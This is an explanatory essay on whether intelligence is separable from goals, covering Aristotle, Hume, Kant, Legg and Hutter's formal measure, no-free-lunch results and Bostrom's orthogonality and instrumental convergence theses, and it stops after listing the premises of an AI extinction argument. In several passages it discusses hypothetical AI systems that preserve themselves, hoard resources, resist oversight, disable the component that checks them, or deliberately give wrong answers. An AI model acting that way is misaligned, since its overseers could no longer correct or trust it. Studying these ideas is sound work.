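# Is Intelligence a Tool That Can Serve Any End, or Is It Tied to Having Goals?

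## The two views and the questions that divide them

Intelligence usually means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Philosophers have long asked how that ability relates to the goals of whoever has it, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask the same question. On one view, intelligence is a very general tool, so the same reasoning can serve a surgeon or a swindler, and only the purpose makes it good or bad. Others tie intelligence more closely to goals, arguing either that nothing can be intelligent without pursuing goals or that anything intelligent enough will end up pursuing them, whatever its makers intended. The choice between these views affects what to expect from AI systems as they grow more capable, and whether governments should focus on the people who use them or on the systems themselves.

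### Cleverness, reason and the good will

Both views appear in Greek ethics of the fourth century BC. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes a faculty that W. D. Ross translates as "cleverness", the ability to do whatever achieves a chosen goal. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. The faculty doesn't choose the goal, so Aristotle accepted that a clever but bad man can calculate correctly, get what he set out to get, and thereby bring a great evil on himself.

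Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what makes a human life good as a whole. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires being good. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and Aristotle thought that only a good person sees the right premise, because wickedness distorts the view. So a clever crook lacks practical wisdom. To tell the two abilities apart, Aristotle compared deliberate mistakes with involuntary ones. A carpenter who spoils a joint on purpose is a better carpenter than one who can't help spoiling it, but in matters of practical wisdom, the person who goes wrong on purpose is the worse of the two.

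Whether Aristotle supports the tool view therefore depends on which of these faculties we call intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, draws almost the same distinction. It treats intelligence as the ability to optimise for a given goal, and wisdom as the ability to judge whether that goal deserves the effort. Part of its evidence is that language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have become much more capable in three years, yet still show faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (stating falsehoods fluently). This supports the distinction less than it appears to, because a fault that persists through several generations of models shows only that greater ability has not removed it. Hallucination also seems at least as much a lack of ability as a lack of wisdom.

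David Hume argued in the eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature* that reason only works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers which things cause which. Neither activity moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and if he cared about nothing that the sum affected, he would not care about the sum. Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is odd, since Hume thinks reason cannot be anything else. G. J. Mattey, in a commentary on the passage, suggests that Hume meant we ought only to *regard* reason as a slave, because inference is all it does. Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger involves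 neither mistake, so for Hume it is not contrary to reason.

Hume's argument gives some support to both views. Reason can serve any passion, as the tool view requires, but it does nothing without a passion to serve. Aristotle had similarly said that intellect moves nothing unless it is aimed at an end. If Hume and Aristotle are right, an intelligence with no ends could perhaps know things, but something else would have to put that knowledge to use.

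Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the moral half of the tool view in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He began by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement are desirable in many respects, he wrote, but they can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is bad. ("Intelligence" is Thomas Abbott's translation; the Cambridge edition, *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (2012), has "understanding".) Kant later compared the instructions a physician follows to cure a patient with those a poisoner follows to kill one. He considered them equally valuable as skills, since each achieves its purpose perfectly. He added that parents can't know what their children will want in life, so they have them taught skills for all sorts of ends, but commonly neglect to teach them which ends are worth having.

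Kant only partly supports the view that a tool is simply neutral, though. He thought an action's moral worth comes from the will behind it and not from its results, so he would mean something different by "it depends how you use it" than most people do. He also thought that a villain's coolness makes the villain directly more abominable as well as more dangerous, which implies that a talent can make a bad person worse.

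### Four claims that travel together

The tool view holds that intelligence is a general-purpose ability that can be separated from the ends it serves and is good or bad only in how it is used. The goal-structure view includes any account in which intelligence requires, produces or consists in the organised pursuit of goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, presents the intelligence of living things as thoroughly value-laden, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

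People who argue about these views often run four different claims together:

1. One can define intelligence without naming any end (the definition claim).
2. Any level of intelligence could go with any end (the possibility claim).
3. In systems as people actually build them, ability and ends vary independently (the independence claim).
4. The moral worth of intelligence depends only on its use (the worth claim).

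The possibility claim is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, apart from the qualifier "more or less". It is separate from the claims about definition and independence, as a comparison with height and weight shows. We can define height without mentioning weight, but tall people weigh more on average. A tall, light person is still possible. Likewise, defining intelligence without mentioning goals would not show that the two are unrelated in practice, and a correlation between them would not rule out unusual combinations.

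*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that showing strange pairings of intelligence and motivation are possible has almost no bearing on how common they will be. It quotes a definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The definition names no particular end, though the post warns that such skill may be hard to separate from the results one is trying to plan for. Possible pairings could still be rare. For example, nearly everyone who builds AI systems wants them to have motives that people can live with. If such motives are about as easy to build in as any others, most highly capable systems will have them, and ability and ends will go together in practice even though exceptions are possible.

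The post's author also polled readers on what the orthogonality thesis implies. In one version, 14 of 16 respondents picked the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author concedes that the wording made the results less clear, but such a large shift after rewording is consistent with the suspicion that readers had not settled which claim they were endorsing.

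The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the possibility claim but rejects the independence claim. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he worked on safety at the AI company OpenAI, he granted that a superintelligence could care about nothing except making paperclips, just as some extremely intelligent people care mostly about heroin. But he denied that this would happen easily. He wrote that when intelligence and goals are that far apart, someone has usually worked to separate them. Since "orthogonal" means "at right angles", he said he would accept at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

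He argued from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them, and he credited it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also treated the Second World War as a test of this view, arguing that the more moral side attracted better scientists and won partly for that reason. He acknowledged exceptions, including Werner Heisenberg on the German side and A. Q. Khan. He thought the world would have been better off if Khan had never been taught about nuclear weapons.

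A serious limitation of this evidence is that it all concerns human beings. Education works on creatures who already have social instincts, so its good effects on them may tell us little about a mind that starts without any. According to the forum post, every highly intelligent being anyone has observed comes from the same evolutionary root. That might mean that a mind with another origin would have quite different motives, or that only this sort of origin produces high intelligence. Aaronson used to deny that intelligence and goals are independent, but he has since become unsure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post named after a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice".

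The worth claim is independent of the other three. Someone might believe that very able minds nearly always acquire good ends, and still hold that the ability is good only because of those ends. Someone else might agree with Aristotle that practical and philosophic wisdom are both worth choosing for themselves, even if neither produces anything, and also think that villains are often brilliant.

### The hired expert and the reference book

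"Separable from ends" has two meanings, and most of the confusion between the tool view and its rivals comes from sliding between them.

Suppose that Kant's physician and poisoner are one chemist with two clients. He uses the same knowledge of doses for a cure and a murder, so his ability is separable from particular ends, meaning that it could serve many different goals. But he is pursuing a goal in both cases. He adopts the client's aim, looks for a way around obstacles, and wants his fee. The pharmacology handbook on his shelf also helps with both the cure and the murder, but it pursues no goal. It illustrates ability that is separable from having ends, meaning ability that could exist in a system with no goals of its own.

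Neither kind of separation guarantees the other. Perhaps every intelligent system must have some goal, but any goal will do, in which case intelligence would always resemble the chemist and never the handbook. Or perhaps a system can be intelligent without goals, but once it has any, only certain ones are compatible with great understanding. Several of the people most worried about advanced AI hold something like the chemist position. They agree with the tool view that intelligence could serve any end, but disagree that an intelligent system will stay idle until someone uses it.

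The handbook is an imperfect illustration because a book can't answer questions its writers didn't foresee. A better one is a machine that answers new questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level AI to systems far beyond it, calls such machines oracles and considers it theoretically possible to have very high, perhaps superhuman, cognitive ability without pursuing goals. This is again a claim about possibility. It leaves open whether an oracle would be harder to build than a system with goals, and whether anyone who had one would resist connecting it to something it could control.

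There is also the prior question of what counts as having a goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a purely behavioural test: a system has agency if it steers outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. A chess program passes because it moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and the test doesn't require that it want to win. Much ordinary software passes too. Other researchers look inside the system, for example by training a second program to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that both methods have trouble distinguishing one goal from another that merely describes it in finer detail. The chess program's games may fit the goal of winning, of winning by checkmate, and of making the move with the highest score. Aaronson raised the same problem about ChatGPT, whose goal could be described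 as being helpful, predicting the next bit of text, both, or neither. Researchers who report a change in a system's goals have to state which description they are using, or the finding means very little.

### Goals and training in AI systems

A final goal is pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Hume described the difference before either term existed. He wrote that willing the means is "only secondary" and that we become indifferent to an action once we discover it won't produce the effect we wanted. We can therefore roughly tell which kind of goal an agent has by showing it that the goal no longer helps to reach another, and seeing whether it keeps trying.

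Agents with very different final goals might share many instrumental ones, an overlap called instrumental convergence. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) repeats the stock example of a machine that exists to make paperclips and therefore seeks resources and its own continued operation. Both would be just as useful for almost any other purpose. The extent of this convergence is disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that the philosopher Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but does not think the pursuit of power is one of them.

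An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A language model need not be an agent. It is a large network of simple connected units that learns from text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers make it. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical images for a model meant to help radiologists. In reinforcement learning, the developer's program gives the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct.

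"Reward" is a signal that changes the model during training. The word is misleading for newcomers because the trained model does not necessarily seek reward, or seek anything. Whether and when it does is one of the main disputes between the two views. Developers can also turn a model into part of an agent without further training, by adding software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan ahead and act on the world. The same model may therefore be closer to the handbook in one product and closer to the chemist in another.

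The distinction between capability and propensity also matters for interpreting experiments. A capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to, and a propensity is what it tends to do, given its capabilities. For example, a locksmith may be able to burgle houses but have no tendency to do so.

The two views disagree about what happens as capabilities grow. Aaronson, giving the tool view's forecast, called it entirely plausible that AI will transform civilisation in the form of tools and services that can no more plot against anyone than Windows 11 can. Safety work would then be important in roughly the way that aviation safety is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead predicts that tools will evolve towards agency, because complex real-world tasks demand independent decisions under uncertainty, and that agents may come to protect themselves and resist oversight. *The Evolutionary Origin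 of Values* also ties intelligence to goals, but it calls scenarios of runaway instrumental goals highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The goal-structure column below therefore includes opposing positions on danger.

| As systems become more capable | Tool view | Goal-structure view |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The range of purposes that users can achieve | The organised pursuit of goals, possibly including goals that nobody chose |
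| Systems that only answer questions | Remain possible at every level of ability | Stay limited, or turn into agents |
| Training a system towards a new goal | Redirects the ability and leaves it intact | May disturb other goals, or the ability itself |
| Main danger | Misuse by people, and ordinary malfunctions | Loss of control over the system, unless its values develop along with its intelligence |
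| Where rules should apply | To users and uses | To the system and the way its developer trains it |

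## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as success across many goals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to a person, a dog, a robot or a computer program. Their definition mentions goals but no particular goal, so it is a good test of the claim that one can define intelligence without naming any end. It also comes with a formula, which shows exactly how goals enter the definition.

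### From seventy definitions to a formula

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some mention no goal. One dictionary, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to learn, understand and think about things. The psychologist C. L. Burt wanted tests to measure only a child's intellect, excluding the effects of zeal, interest and industry. Other definitions centre on goals. R. J. Sternberg, for example, called intelligence the skill of achieving whatever you want in life.

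Legg and Hutter looked for what the definitions had in common and settled on one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They meant the ability to achieve many different goals, including goals the agent has never faced before, and not just its own. If only an agent's own goals mattered, a machine whose only aim was to stay switched off would count as highly intelligent, because it would succeed almost everywhere.

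Legg and Hutter put their definition of intelligence into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In each round, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins while the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is the money won. "One head" is the best guess if the coins are fair, but a good learner would change its guess if they turned out biased.

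Legg and Hutter use a reward because an agent may not understand language, so nobody can tell it what to do. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it with food. In a narrow sense, a dog in training always has the same goal, perhaps to get more treats, but the trainer can make the treats depend on almost any trick.

The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

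- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward that could come next. E is the set of all environments that follow rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
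- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results everywhere.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Intelligence tests already do this. The expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

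Breadth matters a great deal in this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment.

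The formula includes the goal in the environment, μ, rather than giving it a separate symbol, because the environment's rule determines which actions earn reward. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore two different environments. Their shortest programs should be nearly the same length, so they get similar weights, and an agent needs to do well at both to get full credit. This is about as close as a formula could come to the tool view's idea of an ability that can serve opposite ends. But an agent's score also depends heavily on how the weights are set.

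### Four goals and one signal

A much smaller case shows how the weights affect the overall score. An agent sees a signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then answers 0 or 1. There are four possible goals: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the signal, or reverse it. An answer scores 1 if it fits the goal and 0 otherwise. The middle columns of the table show each policy's average score under each goal, and the last three show its overall score under different weightings of the goals.

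| Policy | Goal: always 0 | Goal: always 1 | Goal: copy | Goal: reverse | Equal weights | Weights 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 | Last two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always answer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Reverse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
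| Do what the stated goal requires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, every fixed policy scores 0.50, because for either signal, 0 is the right answer under two of the goals and 1 is right under the other two. Flipping a coin would do just as well. Under the uneven weights, copying beats reversing by 0.55 to 0.45, but only because the goal of copying has three times the weight of the goal of reversing. If those two weights were swapped, reversing would win by the same margin without any change to either policy.

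The agent in the bottom row receives the goal before it answers, and it scores 1.00 under every weighting. An ability can therefore be general-purpose in two ways. It may suit the goals that carry most of the weight, which makes it general-purpose only relative to that weighting, or it may take the goal as an input, as the hired chemist does.

Nobody tells Legg and Hutter's agents the goal, but they can work it out from the reward. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds with the same goal throughout, and the agent gets a reward after each right answer. After one mistake on a signal, a careful learner knows the right answer to it, so it makes at most one mistake on each of the two signals and gets at least 98 rounds right under any of the four goals. This only works because the goal stays the same. If the right answer could change every round, and every possible sequence of right answers were equally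 likely, earlier rewards would not help the learner predict the next answer. It could then expect only 50 right answers, the same as the coin-flipper.

### No free lunch, and the choice of weights

The tie under equal weights is a simpler result related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems concern search, which means finding a good option by trying options one at a time. An objective function gives every option a score, and a search algorithm uses the scores it has seen so far to decide what to try next. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), the original theorem establishes that any two deterministic search algorithms that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average across all possible objective functions, so none of them beats random search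 on average.

The formal version in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) makes the reason clearer. If every objective function is equally likely, the scores found by every algorithm have the same probability distribution. Each untried option is like a fresh roll of a die, and earlier rolls carry no information about it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares a method that moves towards better scores with one that moves towards worse scores. Each beats the other on the same number of functions.

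One objection is that nobody needs to optimise every possible function. Most are patternless, and *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* notes that many would never come up in a real problem. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which option gets which score always produces a function in the set. They think the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property.

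Legg and Hutter reply similarly to critics who think the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They point out that the theorem assumes equal weights, whereas their formula gives more weight to simple environments. This is a good reply to the charge of impossibility, but in making it they concede that an agent can be better than others overall only because some environments count for more. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* describes a further theorem that compares algorithms across weightings instead of functions. An algorithm that does better than another under some weightings must do correspondingly worse under the rest. So a defender of the measure needs a reason to prefer weighting by simplicity, and can't get one by averaging over all the alternatives.

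Measuring simplicity still requires a choice, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes each weight by at most a constant factor, but Legg and Hutter admitted that this could still change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. A difference of only two bits in program length changes a weight by a factor of four. In the four-goal game, the goal of copying had only three times the weight of the goal of reversing, and swapping those weights reversed the ranking.

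In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum with some choices of reference machine, and that any policy a computer can carry out scores arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice. For example, with some reference machine, the policy "always answer 0" gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score.

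Prediction doesn't have this weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine causes an ideal predictor to make only a fixed number of extra mistakes, and that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. (Yudkowsky and Soares later divided intelligence into prediction and steering, and the guarantee covers only prediction.) The difference arises because a predictor finds out what happened whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. An agent that starts out convinced that an action is disastrous may never try it, and so never learn that it was wrong.

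It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Leike and Hutter chose their priors to make AIXI fail, and a result about contrived machines doesn't refute the expectation that simple machines will mostly agree. But just requiring a natural machine can't settle the matter. We could require a machine that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, we would then have to choose the standard machine.

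### Attempts to do without the goals

Several later proposals change how goals enter the measure or try to leave them out. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) makes the goals explicit. His version of the formula has one set of weights for environments and another for goals within each environment, and it gives the agent its current goal as an input. The four-goal game fits this scheme, with 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 as the weights on goals. Goertzel's measure gives an agent's intelligence relative to whatever weights someone supplies, and he doesn't claim to have found the correct ones. He also considers skill at achieving goals to be only one aspect of intelligence.

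In 2019 François Chollet, another AI researcher, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to try to test this. In the four-goal game, a device with built-in wiring for copying and a learner that worked out the rule in a few rounds might both end up copying perfectly. A test of skill would give them equal marks, but Chollet's measure favours the learner because the wired device has acquired nothing. This is an improvement if by intelligence we mean the ability to cope with something new. But every skill involves some task, and each task has its own standard of success. Someone has to choose the tasks, so the measure still depends on goals, which now come from that choice instead of from a reward.

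*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to measure intelligence without goals. Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. A table of all 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits to describe and scores about 0.01. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits but works on numbers of any length, so its score rises with the size of the numbers, to about 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand. Choi counts a system as knowing a subject if its score grows without limit while its description stays the same length. Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the measure captures the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, and that nobody has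 to specify the goals.

This has some merit, since the school method of multiplication doesn't pursue a goal in any ordinary sense, yet it meets Choi's criterion. But Choi accepts that the count of outputs is relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and that whether the outputs are correct is a separate question, judged by the domain's standard. In the four-goal game, copying and reversing each have two possible outputs and need programs of about the same length, so they get about the same score. "Always answer 0" has only one output, so it scores zero even if someone wants the answer 0. Pure random noise also technically meets Choi's criterion, and Choi relies on correctness to exclude it. So the measure doesn't require a system to pursue a goal, but it still needs a standard of success to distinguish intelligence from noise.

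Choi regards the measure as complementary to Legg and Hutter's. One measures what a fixed mechanism can do within a domain, and the other the ability to devise a suitable mechanism for each new environment.

A more radical response is to deny that all these results can be measured on one scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who think intelligence is a single universal capacity, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities with no common measure. They classify Legg and Hutter as realists and cite the weights as evidence, since adding up results from different environments assumes the results are comparable.

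Their example on the pluralist side is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This method works very well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest. A realist can reply that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path, using different methods. Pluralists answer that "planning a path" is an observer's description, and that no such problem exists for the ant. The pluralist view still includes goals, but they belong to each particular pairing of a creature with its surroundings, and an ability that exists only within such a pairing is hard to separate from the end it serves.

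The pluralists are right that a ranking needs weights when each agent wins on some goals and loses on others. But they go too far if they reject every comparison between systems. The agent that is told the goal does at least as well as copying under all four goals, so it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. Pluralism also has a problem that Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then everything that survives is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

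### Knowing the answer and giving it

Legg and Hutter's formula can't settle whether an ability could exist in a system with no goals, which is a separate question from which goals the ability can serve. Another agent in the four-goal game shows why. This agent also hears the goal and works out the right answer, but it deliberately gives the wrong one. It scores 0.00 under every weighting, although it needs exactly the same understanding as the agent that scores 1.00, so the formula measures ability together with a tendency to use it for the reward on offer. Legg and Hutter seem aware of such cases, since they call the random agent the least intelligent "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

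Legg and Hutter also wrote that an agent with no objective could perhaps be intelligent in an abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a reason to leave such an agent out of a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence without goals is impossible. The claim about practical consequences is also doubtful, since a system without aims might hold knowledge that somebody else could extract and use.

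A high score doesn't show that the system has goals of its own, either. An "agent" in the formula is any rule that maps histories to actions. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether the rule is a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Such a table could score well without wanting reward or keeping track of it, and so would be closer to the handbook than to the chemist.

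Ability and reward are less separate in people and animals than the formula suggests. Legg and Hutter concede that human reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, and that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" to interpret events and assign rewards. They put the reward in the environment partly for convenience. Giving the agent full control of it would also make the measure meaningless, because a perfect agent could award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. Because the division between an ability inside the agent and a goal outside it is a modeling choice, it isn't evidence that real minds divide in the same place.

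The same choice causes trouble when researchers test people. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that two AI agents can compete for the same reward, but a person's score on a puzzle game depends partly on how much the points matter to that person. This is the effect of zeal and interest that Burt wanted to rule out. *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that people's skill at inventing new objectives for themselves may be an important part of human-like intelligence. A measure that supplies the reward from outside also gives no direct credit for working out what is worth pursuing.

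*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and argues that intelligence requires motivation, because acting towards a goal requires ranking some things as better than others. But it assumes that accomplishing goals is a core component of intelligence, so its definition already contains most of the conclusion. The paper also warns against inferring that intelligence needs a living body just because every intelligent agent so far has had one, and a similar caution applies to motivation. Legg and Hutter's formula supports the tool view's claim that one ability can serve many ends, relative to some weighting of those ends. It leaves open whether that ability could exist in something with no ends at all, because it measures only how much reward an agent obtains, not how the agent obtains it.

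## Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the objections to it

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence by success across many goals, but they didn't ask which goals a very intelligent machine might have. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that it could have almost any. He first warned against assuming that other minds resemble ours. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably have evolved to care about things like food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

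### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is a slightly weaker form of the possibility claim. It says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He includes "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, or enough processing power for those motives to guide its decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to become stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

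One objection is that great intelligence would bring certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would bring certain motives. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, the objection fails. But philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- Beliefs can motivate by themselves, but a strong enough standing desire outweighs them.
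- Some beliefs can motivate by themselves, but even unlimited intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent will acquire those beliefs.
- A machine could plan superbly without having anything like human beliefs or desires, and its builders could aim it at any goal.

The standing desire is the most convincing of these, since people often give in to cravings against their better judgement. The alien machine helps least, because someone who doubts the thesis will also doubt that builders could aim such a machine at any goal they liked.

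Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his dental work for Tuesdays. Defining intelligence as planning skill protects the thesis from many objections, but it also limits what the thesis claims. Most of the later disputes are about whether a machine could plan well enough to be dangerous without also having the rest of what we call intelligence.

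### Predicting a machine with unknown goals

Bostrom thought there were at least three ways to predict a machine's behaviour, even if machines could have almost any goal. If we know what its designers want, and they are competent enough to build that goal in stably, we can expect the machine to pursue it. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if we know nothing about its final goal, we may be able to work out what would be useful for almost any goal.

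This last method rests on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides staying in existence and acquiring resources, he suggests becoming more intelligent, improving technology and keeping one's current final goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, will calculate fewer of them if someone gives it a different goal. A modest final goal may not limit what an agent seeks. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use ever more resources to check the count, as long as it loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do.

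The argument applies only to a system that pursues a final goal, which a pharmacology handbook, for example, does not. The case for self-preservation also requires a goal that extends into the future. Bostrom listed exceptions even among agents that have goals. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust its promises. It might prefer to be less intelligent if thinking uses more resources than its benefits justify, as with the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Acquiring ever more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful rivals. The thesis therefore predicts some of what agents will seek but not the particular actions they will take to get it.

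### Armstrong's ways of building the combinations

Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis only briefly, but his colleague Stuart Armstrong defended it at greater length in *General purpose intelligence*. Armstrong first narrowed the thesis by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up. He then argued that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

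Armstrong began with Hutter's AIXI, which accepts any reward signal. Nobody can build AIXI, so he imagined an agent with similarly unlimited resources and some goal G, which sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If the design works, such a machine is possible, even though its designer isn't. The argument depends on the agent succeeding, and Armstrong defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who rejects it has to make very strong claims. For example, they have to say that a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with goal G would fail even with a million years and huge resources.

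For machines about as intelligent as people, Armstrong pointed to the variety of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. He extended the range with a thought experiment in which someone has a gun to their head. They will do almost anything the gunman wants, and the gun doesn't make them any less intelligent. A program could play both roles, with a simple part that checks progress towards G and punishes failure, and a capable part that wants above all to avoid punishment. This arrangement looks less stable than he suggested. By the logic of instrumental convergence, the capable part has a good reason to disable the part that punishes it, so the program would reliably pursue G only while the capable part couldn't do that. Armstrong answered that a human-like capable part would soon adopt G as its own goal, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors.

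His best argument concerns oracles, the question-answering machines described earlier. Suppose someone connects a superintelligent oracle to a human-level agent with goal G. The agent asks what each possible action would lead to, then chooses whichever is best for G. Together they make a superintelligent system with goal G. So if superintelligence is incompatible with G, it must be impossible to build such an oracle. This argument doesn't require any exotic psychology, but to show that intelligence is separable from particular ends, it assumes that a machine could answer questions superbly and impartially, whatever the questioner's ends. Someone who thinks that such a machine would need goals of its own, and that those goals would affect its answers, has no reason to accept this assumption.

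### One word and two kinds of intelligence

The thesis is half of a well-known argument that AI might cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

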